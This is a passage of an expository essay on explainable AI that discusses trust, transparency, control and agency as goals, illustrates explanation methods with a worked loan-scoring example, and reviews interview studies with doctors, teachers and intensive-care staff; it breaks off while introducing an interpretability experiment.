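# Trust, Transparency, Control and Agency as Goals of Explainable AI, and What Users Can Do with Explanations

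## What explainable AI is and the goals set for it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. In XAI, an explanation is information given to a person about why a system produced an output or how the system works in general. Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In each case, somebody has to act on a result without having seen how the system produced it. The label XAI became popular only in the 2010s, but MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, already had a large explanation component, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025).

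Such explanations matter to two kinds of people. A user works with the system's output, as a loan officer does with a credit score. A decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as the loan applicant, who may never see the system.

### Opaque models and interpretable ones

The model is the part of an AI system that turns inputs into a prediction. Some models, such as a formula with three terms, are short enough to read, but deep neural networks are far too large. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) attribute the opacity of these networks to their hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Current large language models have billions of parameters. Even if a bank published every parameter of its network, applicants would not understand its decisions, because a single parameter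 seldom stands for anything a person would recognise and the output depends on all of them together.

Researchers call a model interpretable by design if people can understand it without further tools. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three meanings of this. Simulatability means that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input and parameter has a plain meaning. Algorithmic transparency means that mathematicians can prove how the training procedure behaves, for instance that it always arrives at the same solution. Short linear formulas tend to do well on all three, and the American credit-scoring company FICO gave interpretability as a reason for building its credit models with logistic regression, a linear method. But Lipton warned that the type of model guarantees very little, because a linear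 formula with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

The usual reason for putting up with an opaque model is accuracy. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, set out the argument in its general form. The interpretable models I are a subset of all the available models M, so

best accuracy in I ≤ best accuracy in M,

and since I is usually much the smaller set, anyone who insists on interpretability will almost always pay for it in accuracy. Zhou and Danks reject the conclusion that interpretability is therefore a luxury, because accuracy is only one of the things people want from a system. (The inequality also allows a tie, so the price needs measuring in each case.) A medical example that Lipton retells gives their objection some force. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients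 who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real: hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, and more of them survived. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed aggressive treatment would have withdrawn the very care that produced the pattern. The accuracy score gives no hint of this, whereas a doctor who can read the model may notice that asthma counts in the wrong direction.

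When nobody can read a model, researchers explain it afterwards, or "post hoc". Typically, a second algorithm feeds the model varied inputs, records the outputs and summarises how they are related. LIME, a popular method, fits a small linear formula to the model's behaviour near one case. This explanation is local because it covers a single output, whereas a global explanation describes the whole model. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that post hoc methods respond to the complexity of one algorithm by adding another. The summary may also misdescribe the model, a risk that interpretable models avoid. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the output. Lipton feared that designers who tune explanations to satisfy people would end up with plausible but misleading ones, and pointed to admissions officers who credit "leadership" for choices that in fact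 depend on race or gender.

### One refused loan, three kinds of explanation

Suppose that a bank scores loan applicants with the rule

score = 0.04 × income in thousands of euros − 0.5 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in job

and approves anyone who reaches 1.5. An applicant with an income of €35,000, one missed payment and three years in the job scores 1.4 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the bank refuses the loan. This rule is interpretable by design, so anyone can check an explanation of it against the arithmetic. If the bank replaced the rule with a neural network that used three hundred inputs, explanations would still arrive in the same format, but neither the loan officer nor the applicant could check them by hand.

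**Feature attribution** assigns each input its share of the output. For this applicant, the shares are +1.4 for income, −0.5 for the missed payment and +0.3 for years in the job. The loan officer can see that only the missed payment lowered the score, and can check whether that record is correct. The applicant learns how much each input counted, but not what would have been enough for approval, because the list doesn't include the threshold.

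An input's share also depends on the starting point. The figures above start from zero, whereas SHAP, probably the best-known attribution method, starts from the model's average output. Suppose the bank's average applicant earns €40,000, has 0.2 missed payments and has spent five years in the job, which gives an average score of 2.0. Measured from that average, the refused applicant's shares are −0.2 for income, −0.4 for the missed payment and −0.2 for years in the job. These add up to −0.8, the difference between the average of 2.0 and the applicant's 1.2. Income raised the applicant's score more than any other input when measured from zero, but lowers it when measured from the average, and both lists are correct. With complex models, software usually has to approximate the SHAP values, and Martens and colleagues note that two runs on the same case can then identify different inputs as important.

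**A counterfactual explanation** names a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. The applicant is 0.3 short. An income of €42,500 would have closed the gap, as would six years in the job, a clean payment record (which gives 1.7), or a combination such as €40,000 and four years. This gives the applicant a target and shows the officer how near the case was to approval. But somebody has to choose which counterfactual to give, and one of them depends on a past missed payment that the applicant can no longer change. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that reports a counterfactual about income, job tenure and loan size but withholds another showing that the same applicant would have got the loan as a man. They also point out that a bank might prefer to give no counterfactual at all, since a precise one discloses its threshold.

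**Example-based explanation** shows similar cases. The bank might show that it refused someone with €34,000, one missed payment and three years in the job (score 1.16), and approved someone with €36,000, no missed payments and three years (score 1.74). An officer who is used to comparing files can judge whether the cases are alike, including in ways the rule ignores. The applicant learns that the bank treated a similar person the same way, but has to work out which difference from the approved case mattered. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, add that examples can mislead when the training data cover some kinds of cases much better than others.

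Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The three explanations address only the first question. They describe the system's rule but don't show whether people with a missed payment really do default more often, an omission that matters more to the officer than to the applicant. On Zhou and Danks's account, users need to know what a system is for and under what conditions it performs acceptably, and can mostly do without its inner workings. People affected by the system can at best influence its inputs, so they need to know how different inputs would have changed the result. Only engineers need to know the internal process, because they have to repair the system. If this is right, the counterfactual suits the applicant fairly well, but the officer mainly needs to know for which applicants the score is reliable, and none of the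 three explanations provides that.

Much of the literature does not distinguish between these groups. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) applies the term "user" to anyone involved in a process that an AI system affects, including clients. It observes that developers, theorists and ethicists write most of the work on explainability, and that users generally write none. The organisations interviewed for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) gave local explanations overwhelmingly to their own engineers and data scientists, who used them to audit models before release, rather than to affected people such as loan applicants.

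### How researchers set the goals

Lists of what explanations are for go back to expert systems, rule-based AI programs such as MYCIN. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) report that the early aims were debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, produced a longer list. In *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2007) described seven possible advantages of an explanation facility: transparency, trust, effectiveness (helping people make good decisions), efficiency (helping them decide faster), satisfaction, persuasiveness and scrutability (roughly, letting people inspect and correct what the system assumes about them). In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012), they added a caution, often missing from later lists, that the aims can be incompatible, so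 anyone who evaluates an explanation has to state which aim they are testing. For example, a persuasive explanation may sell a film that the viewer then regrets watching.

The best-known statement of XAI's purpose comes from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which planned an XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asked for techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress report by the programme's manager (Gunning, 2017), turned this goal into questions a user might ask the system, from "Why did you do that?" to "How do I correct an error?". The word "appropriately" is important because it asks for trust that fits the system's quality, which may mean less trust than before.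 *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), omits the word when restating the goal, though perhaps only as shorthand. The programme's 2016 web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, described the intended users as "future warfighters". They are users in the strict sense, and none of them is in the position of the loan applicant.

Also in 2016, Lipton reviewed the machine learning literature and found five reasons people wanted interpretable models: trust, causality (clues about cause and effect), transferability (whether a model will hold up in new conditions), informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. Few authors had argued for any of these reasons, and Lipton complained that many papers "proclaim interpretability axiomatically". An argument based on trust, for example, would have had to settle what trust means. If it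 means confidence that a model performs well, a good accuracy score should be enough and interpretability adds nothing. If it means a feeling of ease, that feeling might not do people any good.

The large surveys that followed produced different lists of goals. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 contributions and identified nine goals, noting that almost none of the papers fully agreed on what an explainable model should achieve. Informativeness was a goal in more than a hundred papers, trustworthiness in nine and privacy awareness in one. Mohseni and colleagues reviewed 226 papers and identified eight goals, which they divided by users' expertise. The goals for novices are algorithmic transparency, trust and reliance, bias mitigation and privacy awareness; those for data experts are inspecting and tuning models; and those for AI experts are interpretability and debugging.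 In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) examined what different groups want. They distinguished users (their examples are doctors, loan officers, judges and hiring managers) from affected parties, developers, deployers and regulators, and collected 29 things that at least one of these groups is supposed to want.

The lists overlap on trust and something like transparency, but less on other goals. The entries below are the nearest equivalents, and some match only loosely.

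| List | Trust | Transparency | Control | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tintarev and Masthoff | trust | transparency | scrutability | none |
| Lipton | trust | informativeness | none | none |
| DARPA | appropriately trust | understand | effectively manage | none |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | trustworthiness | informativeness | interactivity | none |
| Mohseni and colleagues | user trust and reliance | algorithmic transparency | none | none |
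| Langer and colleagues | trust | transparency | controllability | autonomy |

Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021) reviewed 222 papers in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* and found that researchers use "transparent", "explainable", "scrutable" and similar terms interchangeably, while making different assumptions about what users want to know and what they will do with that knowledge.

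Langer and colleagues also recorded whether each source had tested its claim. For trust, they list 67 publications that assert a benefit without investigating it empirically and 11 that investigated it. Of those 11, two found supporting evidence, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. For transparency, the counts are 25 untested and 4 tested, and for controllability, 9 and 2. Nine publications claimed that explanations would help people keep their autonomy, but none tested this. The sources came from a term search that ended around the start of 2021, so the figures are dated and cover only a sample of the literature. Still, the field seems to have adopted its goals first and left most of the testing for later.

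One likely reason is that, according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), researchers often built XAI algorithms with no particular use in mind, or mainly so that model developers could inspect their own models. Developers can tell fairly quickly whether an explanation helped them find a bug, but finding out whether it improved a loan officer's trust or an applicant's autonomy requires a study with human participants.

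*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) still applies the familiar aims of transparency, trust and accountability, now to systems that generate text and images, and states that end users from chatbot users to doctors need explanations they can understand and act on. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, more cautiously treat the link between explanation and trust as a common assumption that needs testing. Martens and colleagues name five purposes of their own, including adoption, the justification of individual decisions and the exposure of faulty reasoning, and warn that a bad explanation can harm any of the five.

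The grouping of XAI's goals into trust, transparency, control and agency comes from *Why Don't You Do Something About It?* (Mansi and Riedl, 2023). Mansi and Riedl needed a short statement of XAI's aims for their framework, which links the information in explanations to the actions users can take. They support each goal with citations but do not argue that these four are the right ones. The grouping leaves out fairness, debugging and scientific discovery, which are prominent in other lists. Its four goals all concern one person's relationship to one system, and they include control and agency, which earlier surveys mostly left out.

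Provisionally, transparency means that a particular person has accurate information about a system in a form they can understand. Trust is a person's attitude that the system will serve them in a situation where they could be harmed. Control is the power to change what the system does or override its output, which the loan officer may have and the applicant almost certainly lacks. Agency is a person's capacity to pursue their own goals through their own choices. For the refused applicant, that might mean earning more, disputing the missed payment or applying to another bank.

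## Why the goals depend on what users can do

An explanation can help the refused loan applicant decide what to do next, but only if several things are true. Mansi and Riedl describe the core assumption of XAI as the idea that explanations change what users know and so put them in a position to act. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The explanation is accurate.
2. The person understands it.
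3. It bears on a choice that the person faces.
4. An action is open to the person.
5. The action has an effect.

The conclusion is that the explanation serves the goal, for example by giving the applicant more agency. An explanation's actionability is the degree to which it enables a person to do something useful, and it depends on all five premises. Many researchers have used the word more narrowly. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) lists studies in which it meant helping programmers fix faulty behaviour, helping radiologists find the part of the body that a report describes, or pointing patients to habits they could change.

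Because the premises build on one another, small losses add up. Suppose that each one holds for 80% of the people for whom all the earlier ones held. The share of people whom the explanation helps is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about a third, although no single step looks bad.

Machine learning researchers mostly test the first premise. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a study with users. (The language model matched the researchers' own answers on 88% of a small sample. The count leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.)

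Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen had found it difficult to explain the results to end users, and 13 had trouble fitting explanations into people's work. Even so, 26 said the methods had helped significantly or moderately, which seems to conflict with the paper's claim that explanations rarely influence real workflows. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. The result may also reflect that 18 of the 34 wanted to debug models, since people who debug a model can usually act on an explanation by changing the model.

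### How each step can fail in the loan case

An explanation is most likely to be inaccurate when the bank uses an opaque model. Suppose that its neural network also gives the applicant a score of 1.2, but gives no further credit for income above €40,000. LIME fits a linear formula near the applicant's €35,000, where every extra €1,000 still adds 0.04, so the formula predicts approval at €42,500. At that income, the network would give the applicant only 1.4, and the bank would refuse again. This happens because, as Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI*, a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere.

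People can also misread an accurate explanation. The SHAP list gives the applicant's income a share of −0.2, and an officer who doesn't know that SHAP measures relative to the average applicant might think that a higher income would have lowered the score. A common test of understanding is whether people can predict the system's output for new inputs. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, reviews experiments in which people who saw feature attributions or counterfactuals did no better on such tests. Prediction may not be the right test, though, because an officer who could predict every score might still not know whether missed payments are a good reason to refuse a loan. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that explanation methods lack a well-defined goal until somebody defines what it means to understand a model or a decision.

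Now suppose the officer reads the list correctly. The applicant is self-employed, the bank has lent to few such people, and the officer must decide whether to send the file to a senior colleague. The list doesn't help with that decision because it doesn't show how often the model is wrong about self-employed people. Moshkovitz and colleagues give a medical example of the same failure. A heatmap may correctly highlight a lesion the radiologist has already found without helping with the diagnosis or what to do next.

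Some explanations, such as the counterfactual about a clean payment record, are relevant to a choice but give the person nothing they can act on. The officer may doubt the record of the missed payment but have no authority to override the score. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that most XAI methods don't specify who may change what. A developer can alter the model's parameters or training data, but a specialist who wants to impose a safety rule may have no power to retrain the model.

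The last failure occurs when a user acts on an explanation and the action has no effect. Suppose the bank's network takes account statements as input, and the explanation names years in the job as an important input. The network's output actually depends on whether salary payments arrive on time. The two are correlated in the data because steady employers keep their staff longer and also pay them on time. An applicant who stays three more years with an employer who pays late will gain nothing. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) presents a method for distinguishing features that cause a model's output from features that are merely associated with it because of some unmeasured factor.

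The four goals depend on different premises of this argument. Transparency requires only accuracy and understanding. If two applicants know exactly why the bank refused them, the system is equally transparent to both, even if only one can do anything about it. Mansi and colleagues suggest that a system must enable practical action to count as transparent, but that makes it hard to describe the applicant who understands the refusal and can't act on it. Trust is an attitude that even a false explanation can produce, so it requires none of the five premises. For trust to fit the system's quality, the person needs accurate information, has to understand it, and has to be able to tell from it whether the system will serve them.

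Control, by contrast, can exist without explanation. An officer with an override button can change the result even if nobody explains it, and needs an explanation only to use the button well. Agency depends on all five premises, but the action can take place outside the bank's system, as when the applicant goes to a competitor. So control and agency depend on what people can do, trust depends on it only partly, and transparency does not depend on it.

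### What researchers list and what doctors and teachers ask for

In a 2023 study, Mansi and Riedl tried to find out which actions XAI researchers had in mind. They selected 30 survey papers for close reading and used 11, leaving out those that catalogued techniques rather than the information in explanations. They began with categories from a guide by the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, and revised them whenever a paper contained something that didn't fit.

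The resulting ten categories of information fall into three groups: how the model relates to the decision; how its makers built and checked it and what its use implies; and how it fits with outside knowledge and its users' circumstances. Almost every paper mentioned information about the individual case, how the model operates, comparisons, and fairness. About half mentioned the model's performance or the circumstances behind its input data. No more than two mentioned the wider implications of following a recommendation, responsibility for the model, knowledge from outside the system, or the system's assumptions about its users. As an example of such assumptions, Mansi and Riedl imagine a notice that a lending model learned from 10,000 applications in the south-eastern United States and may not represent other regions. A loan officer elsewhere could probably do more with that notice than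 with a list of shares.

For each category they listed the actions users could take in response, and sorted these into three classes. Mental-state actions are changes in what users understand or believe about the system and about how they can respond to it. Interface actions, which they call "XAI interactions", include clicking a button to request more information. External actions happen outside the system, such as asking another person for help or abandoning the system. They found many mental-state actions, but only 7 distinct interface actions and 6 external ones. These counts cover only what 11 surveys mentioned, so users may well have had more options.

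In the 2026 study, Mansi and colleagues put the question to nine doctors and five computer science teachers, in interviews that averaged 72 minutes. The doctors imagined using an AI recommendation to choose a drug dose for a hospital patient whom colleagues were also treating. The teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses of different levels. Everyone looked at a mock-up screen with familiar features, including some for actions such as requesting an audit. The screen wasn't interactive, so participants described what they would expect each element to do.

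Their answers yielded 12 categories of information. Two of these resemble what XAI methods produce: how a person's data connect to the output, and how different inputs would change it. Most of the others concern the model's context. Participants most often asked for cross-references to sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards. They also wanted to know who had built the system, what other users had decided, and who else was making decisions about the same patient or student. One doctor would give more weight to a pain specialist's rejection of a recommendation than to a third-year resident's. A teacher who saw an accuracy of 95% asked what happened to the other 5%, and how many of that 5% would know how to correct the error.

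Information about how to get help from the system's makers led to more external actions than any other category, but the help had to come quickly. One doctor wanted an answer to a medical question within about 20 minutes, and a teacher said that waiting a semester for a correction would destroy any faith in the system. If the answer arrives after the doctor has had to prescribe, the doctor can't use it to decide what to prescribe.

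The researchers identified 60 distinct actions, of which 30 were mental-state actions, 13 were interactions with the AI system and 17 were external. The counts of interactions and external actions are far higher than in 2023, partly because the researchers widened the definition. Participants didn't distinguish between the model, its explanations and the rest of the screen, so the 13 interactions include actions such as messaging a colleague through the system.

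The coders recorded 2,190 mental-state actions (82% of the total), 200 interactions with the AI and 270 external actions. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, said they would trust the application more, but acknowledged that this was "not an active verb."

That 82% deserves some caution. The coders recorded about three mental-state actions per quotation across 737 quotations. The catalogue has separate entries for understanding the variables behind the system, the data that influenced the output and the algorithm, and a coarser scheme would have produced a lower count. A second coder's results on 160 of the quotations agreed closely with the first's, which shows that the coding was consistent but not that the scheme had the right level of detail. The method also favoured thoughts over other actions, because participants were thinking aloud in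 front of a screen on which they couldn't do anything.

An interview study like this can show what professionals believe they would want and what actions they have in mind. It is good evidence that they want information no feature attribution contains. It can't show how often they would take these actions at work, whether a particular explanation would cause them to, or whether patients and students would benefit. The researchers also didn't interview any patients or students, who are the decision subjects in these scenarios. Mansi and colleagues call the work formative and offer the catalogue as a tool for designing evaluations. A developer writes down which action each piece of information should lead to, then checks whether users take it.

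### What intensive-care staff need before acting on an alert

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) studied one such decision in more detail in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. In 2024, they interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score. Participants saw cases in which the tool had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate, with explanations from two methods. Each explanation listed the three factors that had contributed most to the prediction. For one patient, the vital sign that set off the alarm was the top factor from one method but was missing from the other method's list.

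Ten of the 14 participants asked for information they could act on in time, such as the trend in a patient's breathing rate or blood pressure, instead of isolated routine figures. A senior nurse remarked that staff already know a longer stay brings more complications, so an explanation that cites length of stay adds little. Such an explanation may be accurate and clear, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Nine participants wanted the patient's history and other illnesses alongside the alert, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. Three wanted the tool to suggest a reason for the deterioration, such as sepsis. Rahman and colleagues add that an alert that comes too early or too late can make staff more anxious.

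The conflict between the two explanations bothered participants much less than one might expect. They cared most that the prediction was right. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it is the staff's job to find out what is wrong with the patient. This poses a difficulty for the five-premise argument, because the useful action was to examine the patient, and an alert with an inaccurate explanation served that purpose nearly as well as one with an accurate explanation.

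However, every prediction in the scenarios was correct, so participants never had to decide whether to leave another patient for an alert that was false, which is probably when an explanation matters most. They also viewed a desktop prototype, with no patient waiting. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most at first and less as clinicians get used to a tool. That is plausible, but none of the participants had worked with an AI-driven tool of this kind, so it is a prediction about their future behaviour.

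### Whether a change of belief is an action

If a change of belief counts as an action, the claim that explanations should enable action risks becoming trivial, because almost anyone who reads an explanation ends up believing something new. Mansi and Riedl admit that mental-state actions are not traditionally part of actionability. They include them because decisions, such as the decision to keep using a system, affect both clicks and external acts without being either. This is reasonable for decisions, but the 2026 catalogue goes much further and counts having feelings about the system as a mental-state action. The boundary with the other classes is also blurred, since one of the 17 external actions, "change state", covers altering one's own mental state.

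If satisfaction counts as an action, an empty explanation can be as actionable as a useful one. The experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared actionable explanations with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. People performed substantially better with the actionable explanations but were just as satisfied with the placebic ones.

A narrower rule would avoid this by counting a change of belief only if the explanation could have contained something that would have led the person to choose differently. Suppose the loan officer checks the payment record whenever a missed payment was decisive. The officer's new belief about this applicant then counts, because a different list would have led to a different choice. If bank policy requires the officer to refuse everyone below 1.5 without further checks, the same belief doesn't count because it can't affect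 the choice. The coders in the 2026 study didn't apply this rule, so it is unknown how many of the 2,190 mental-state actions would meet it.

The rule would be too strict for some purposes. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that understanding a model may itself be the goal, and they exempt scientific research on the internals of neural networks from their criticism. But the rule seems fair for banks and hospitals, which usually justify explanations by what officers, applicants, doctors and patients will do with them.

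### Explanations owed out of respect

Suppose that the applicant is about to emigrate and will never deal with the bank again. Nothing in an explanation could change what the applicant does, yet many people would say that the bank still owes one. Buijsman collects philosophical arguments that point in this direction. One holds that respect for patients' dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis. Another, from the theory of procedural justice, holds that defendants must have an opportunity to be heard even if the court would reach the right verdict without them. (The case for a moral right to explanation belongs with the discussion of agency.)

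Several of these arguments still rely on action. One appeals to informed self-advocacy, which consists largely of navigating the rules to reach one's goals and getting mistakes corrected. Neither is at stake for the emigrant. The bank still has a duty to treat people as owed a reason, which the five-premise argument doesn't capture. But meeting this duty doesn't give the emigrant any control, and the bank shouldn't claim that it does.

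The duty also depends on the first two premises, since a false or incomprehensible explanation hardly shows respect. Respect sometimes requires something other than an explanation. Babic and colleagues describe a model that estimates when a patient will die. Telling the patient how the model reached its estimate doesn't settle whether the patient wanted to know the estimate.

### Reaching the goals without explanation

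The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that the goals require explanation. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justified beliefs or the absence of discrimination. If those ends can be achieved in other ways, researchers who treat opacity as the problem have confused the problem with one of its possible solutions. Buijsman (2023) discusses her cases in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*

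Krishnan appeals to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. An officer could then be justified in believing a score simply because the model has a good record. Buijsman replies that a good overall record is weak evidence about the applicant at hand. Models tend to do worse on unusual cases. Software can flag those cases without any explanation of the model's scores, but it can't show which of them the model has handled sensibly.

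Krishnan proposes checking for discrimination by examining outcomes and training data. A bank's auditor could compare approval rates for men and women with similar finances without access to the model's reasoning. Buijsman largely agrees and regards explanations as optional for this purpose.

Krishnan's hardest case is disagreement between a person and a model. She thinks it is enough to know which features each of them used. If the officer and the model used different features and reached the same verdict, each verdict independently supports the other. If they used the same features and agreed, the officer has some reason to think that people are handling those data well. Buijsman points out that this doesn't help when the two use the same features and disagree. Somebody then has to judge which weighed the features better, and people normally do that by asking for reasons. He allows that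 it is partly an empirical question whether people catch more errors when they understand why a system produced its output.

Babic and colleagues extend Krishnan's argument to trust. People trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works, because they trust the clinical trials and the agencies that approve drugs. So understanding isn't necessary for trust. Babic and colleagues also imagine an organ-allocation algorithm that is simple, open and fair, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less, so understanding isn't sufficient for trust either.

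They propose that people can trust a system they don't understand if it is reliable and there is a good moral justification for how it distributes benefits and harms. The paracetamol example shows that trust can rest on institutions. It is less clear whether the example applies to decisions, since a doctor who can't explain how a drug works can still explain why they prescribed it. Buijsman makes this point about a similar argument involving aspirin. The sports car example partly supports explanation, because the loss of trust is justified and a patient who knew about the rule could object to it or sell the car.

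In medicine, much of the dispute is about how to weigh accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that preferring highly accurate opaque systems to less accurate interpretable ones may reduce the benefits of AI to patients and perhaps even harm them. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a position closer to Krishnan's, that opacity is a problem to the extent that it may hinder making sure a model generalises or helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

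In a 2026 paper, Buijsman tries to answer the critics on their own terms, by looking only at results. The final decision can differ in accuracy from the model, because people often ignore good advice or follow bad advice. People also need to find mistakes afterwards, which is harder if nobody knows the reasoning behind a decision. He concedes that current explanations have done little to improve people's reliance on AI, and that if an opaque system still produces better decisions, outcomes give no reason to reject it. His argument therefore supports better explanations more than existing ones.

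Krishnan's objection succeeds for trust, which can rest on a track record or an institution, and for the mere ability to override a system. It is weakest for the people a system makes decisions about. Buijsman observes that information about a system's aims, performance and biases lets people protest against the system as a whole, but that it's hard to challenge the reasoning behind a single decision with that information alone. A loan applicant who learns that the model is right 95% of the time still doesn't know whether to save more, dispute something in their credit record or apply elsewhere.

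He proposes changing the job that the AI does. Organisations should avoid systems that more or less make the decision and leave a person to check it. They should arrange the work so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the model. A bank might use an opaque model to spot missing documents or inconsistent figures, and leave the officer to decide by criteria the bank has published. The officer would then give the applicant the reasons, and nobody would have to explain the model.

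## Transparency and what an explanation reveals

Transparency is a relation between a system, a person and a purpose, because different people need to know different things about how a system works. This is true even of a bank's model when the bank's officers make every decision. A system is transparent to someone for a purpose if that person has accurate information about it that they can understand and that is enough for the purpose. If the bank prints its three-term scoring rule on every refusal letter, a numerate applicant can work out why their score was 1.2, but not whether the bank treats self-employed people fairly, because that takes data about other applicants. A system can be transparent to someone even if they can't act on the information.

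Zhou and Danks hold a similar view of what they call intelligibility, and accept that it implies a false statement can sometimes make a system more intelligible. For example, the neural network gives no further credit for income above €40,000, but an applicant who will never earn that much loses nothing by believing that every extra €1,000 adds 0.04 to the score. That belief is accurate over the range the applicant needs, though false in general. However, the bank seldom knows that range, and Zhou and Danks recommend giving true information by default.

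Transparency is easy to confuse with three related ideas. **Disclosure** is an organisation's release of information. A bank that publishes every parameter of its network has disclosed a great deal without helping applicants understand its decisions. **Interpretability** is a property of the model. The bank could use a formula that any applicant could follow but keep it secret. **Faithfulness** is a property of an explanation, and a perfectly faithful explanation may still be unreadable or irrelevant to what people want to know. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their goals).

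Transparency also covers facts that no explanation of an output contains. Eiband and colleagues sorted the literature by the questions users might ask, and those under "transparency" included how people had developed the system and whether an intelligent system was involved at all. An applicant who doesn't know that software produced the score has no reason to ask how it did so. In *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency*, Walmsley distinguishes "functional" transparency, which concerns the system's inner workings, from "outward" transparency, which concerns the relations between a system, its developers, its users and the media. Walmsley suggests that outward transparency may be straightforward to achieve.

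### Seeing into a model and seeing through it

Lipton's three levels are still the usual way to classify transparency about a model's inner workings. A person may be able to simulate the whole model, understand its parts, or understand its training, and these levels serve different purposes.

An officer who can simulate the bank's rule can predict the next applicant's score. It is less clear whether someone can simulate a decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, because the tree may have thousands of branches while any one applicant passes through only a dozen. Lipton therefore suggests separating the size of a model from the work needed to reach one output. Applicants might be able to follow their own case through a tree that nobody could understand as a whole.

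Understanding the parts lets the officer say how much a missed payment counts against an applicant. But the meaning of a part can depend on the other parts. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Similarly, the bank's 0.1 per year in the job might shrink or turn negative if the bank added the applicant's age to the rule, since older people have often held their jobs longer. An applicant would therefore be wrong to read 0.1 as the value the bank places on loyalty.

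Understanding how a model is trained helps whoever has to retrain it. Mathematicians can prove how the training behaves for a linear formula, but generally not for a deep network. Lipton calls this level of understanding algorithmic transparency. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead uses the term for models whose calculation from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. A secret linear formula is transparent under Lipton's definition but arguably not under the newer one, so a bank that advertises "algorithmic transparency" tells people little unless it specifies which definition it means.

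The levels of transparency can also conflict. A linear model often needs heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of a deep network. Its training still has provable guarantees, but an applicant can no longer understand those inputs. A deep network can often work from raw inputs that people recognise.

All three levels concern what Andrada, Clowes and Smart call reflective transparency, or seeing into a system. In *Varieties of Transparency*, they extend the idea beyond the algorithm to the energy and labour behind a system and its effects on the people who use it. For example, someone who always navigates by GPS may not notice that their own sense of direction has changed.

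Andrada and colleagues contrast this with transparency-in-use, a notion from the philosophy of mind and technology. A tool is transparent in this sense when the user stops noticing it and focuses on the task. An experienced loan officer may stop noticing the score as a number and just see a risky applicant. Either kind of transparency can exist without the other. People may fully understand how a broken tool works, or use a tool smoothly without being able to understand its inner workings. Andrada and colleagues want designers to consider both, but looking into a system takes attention that the user also needs for the task.

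### An experiment with visible models

That competition for attention may explain the results of the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 3,800 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

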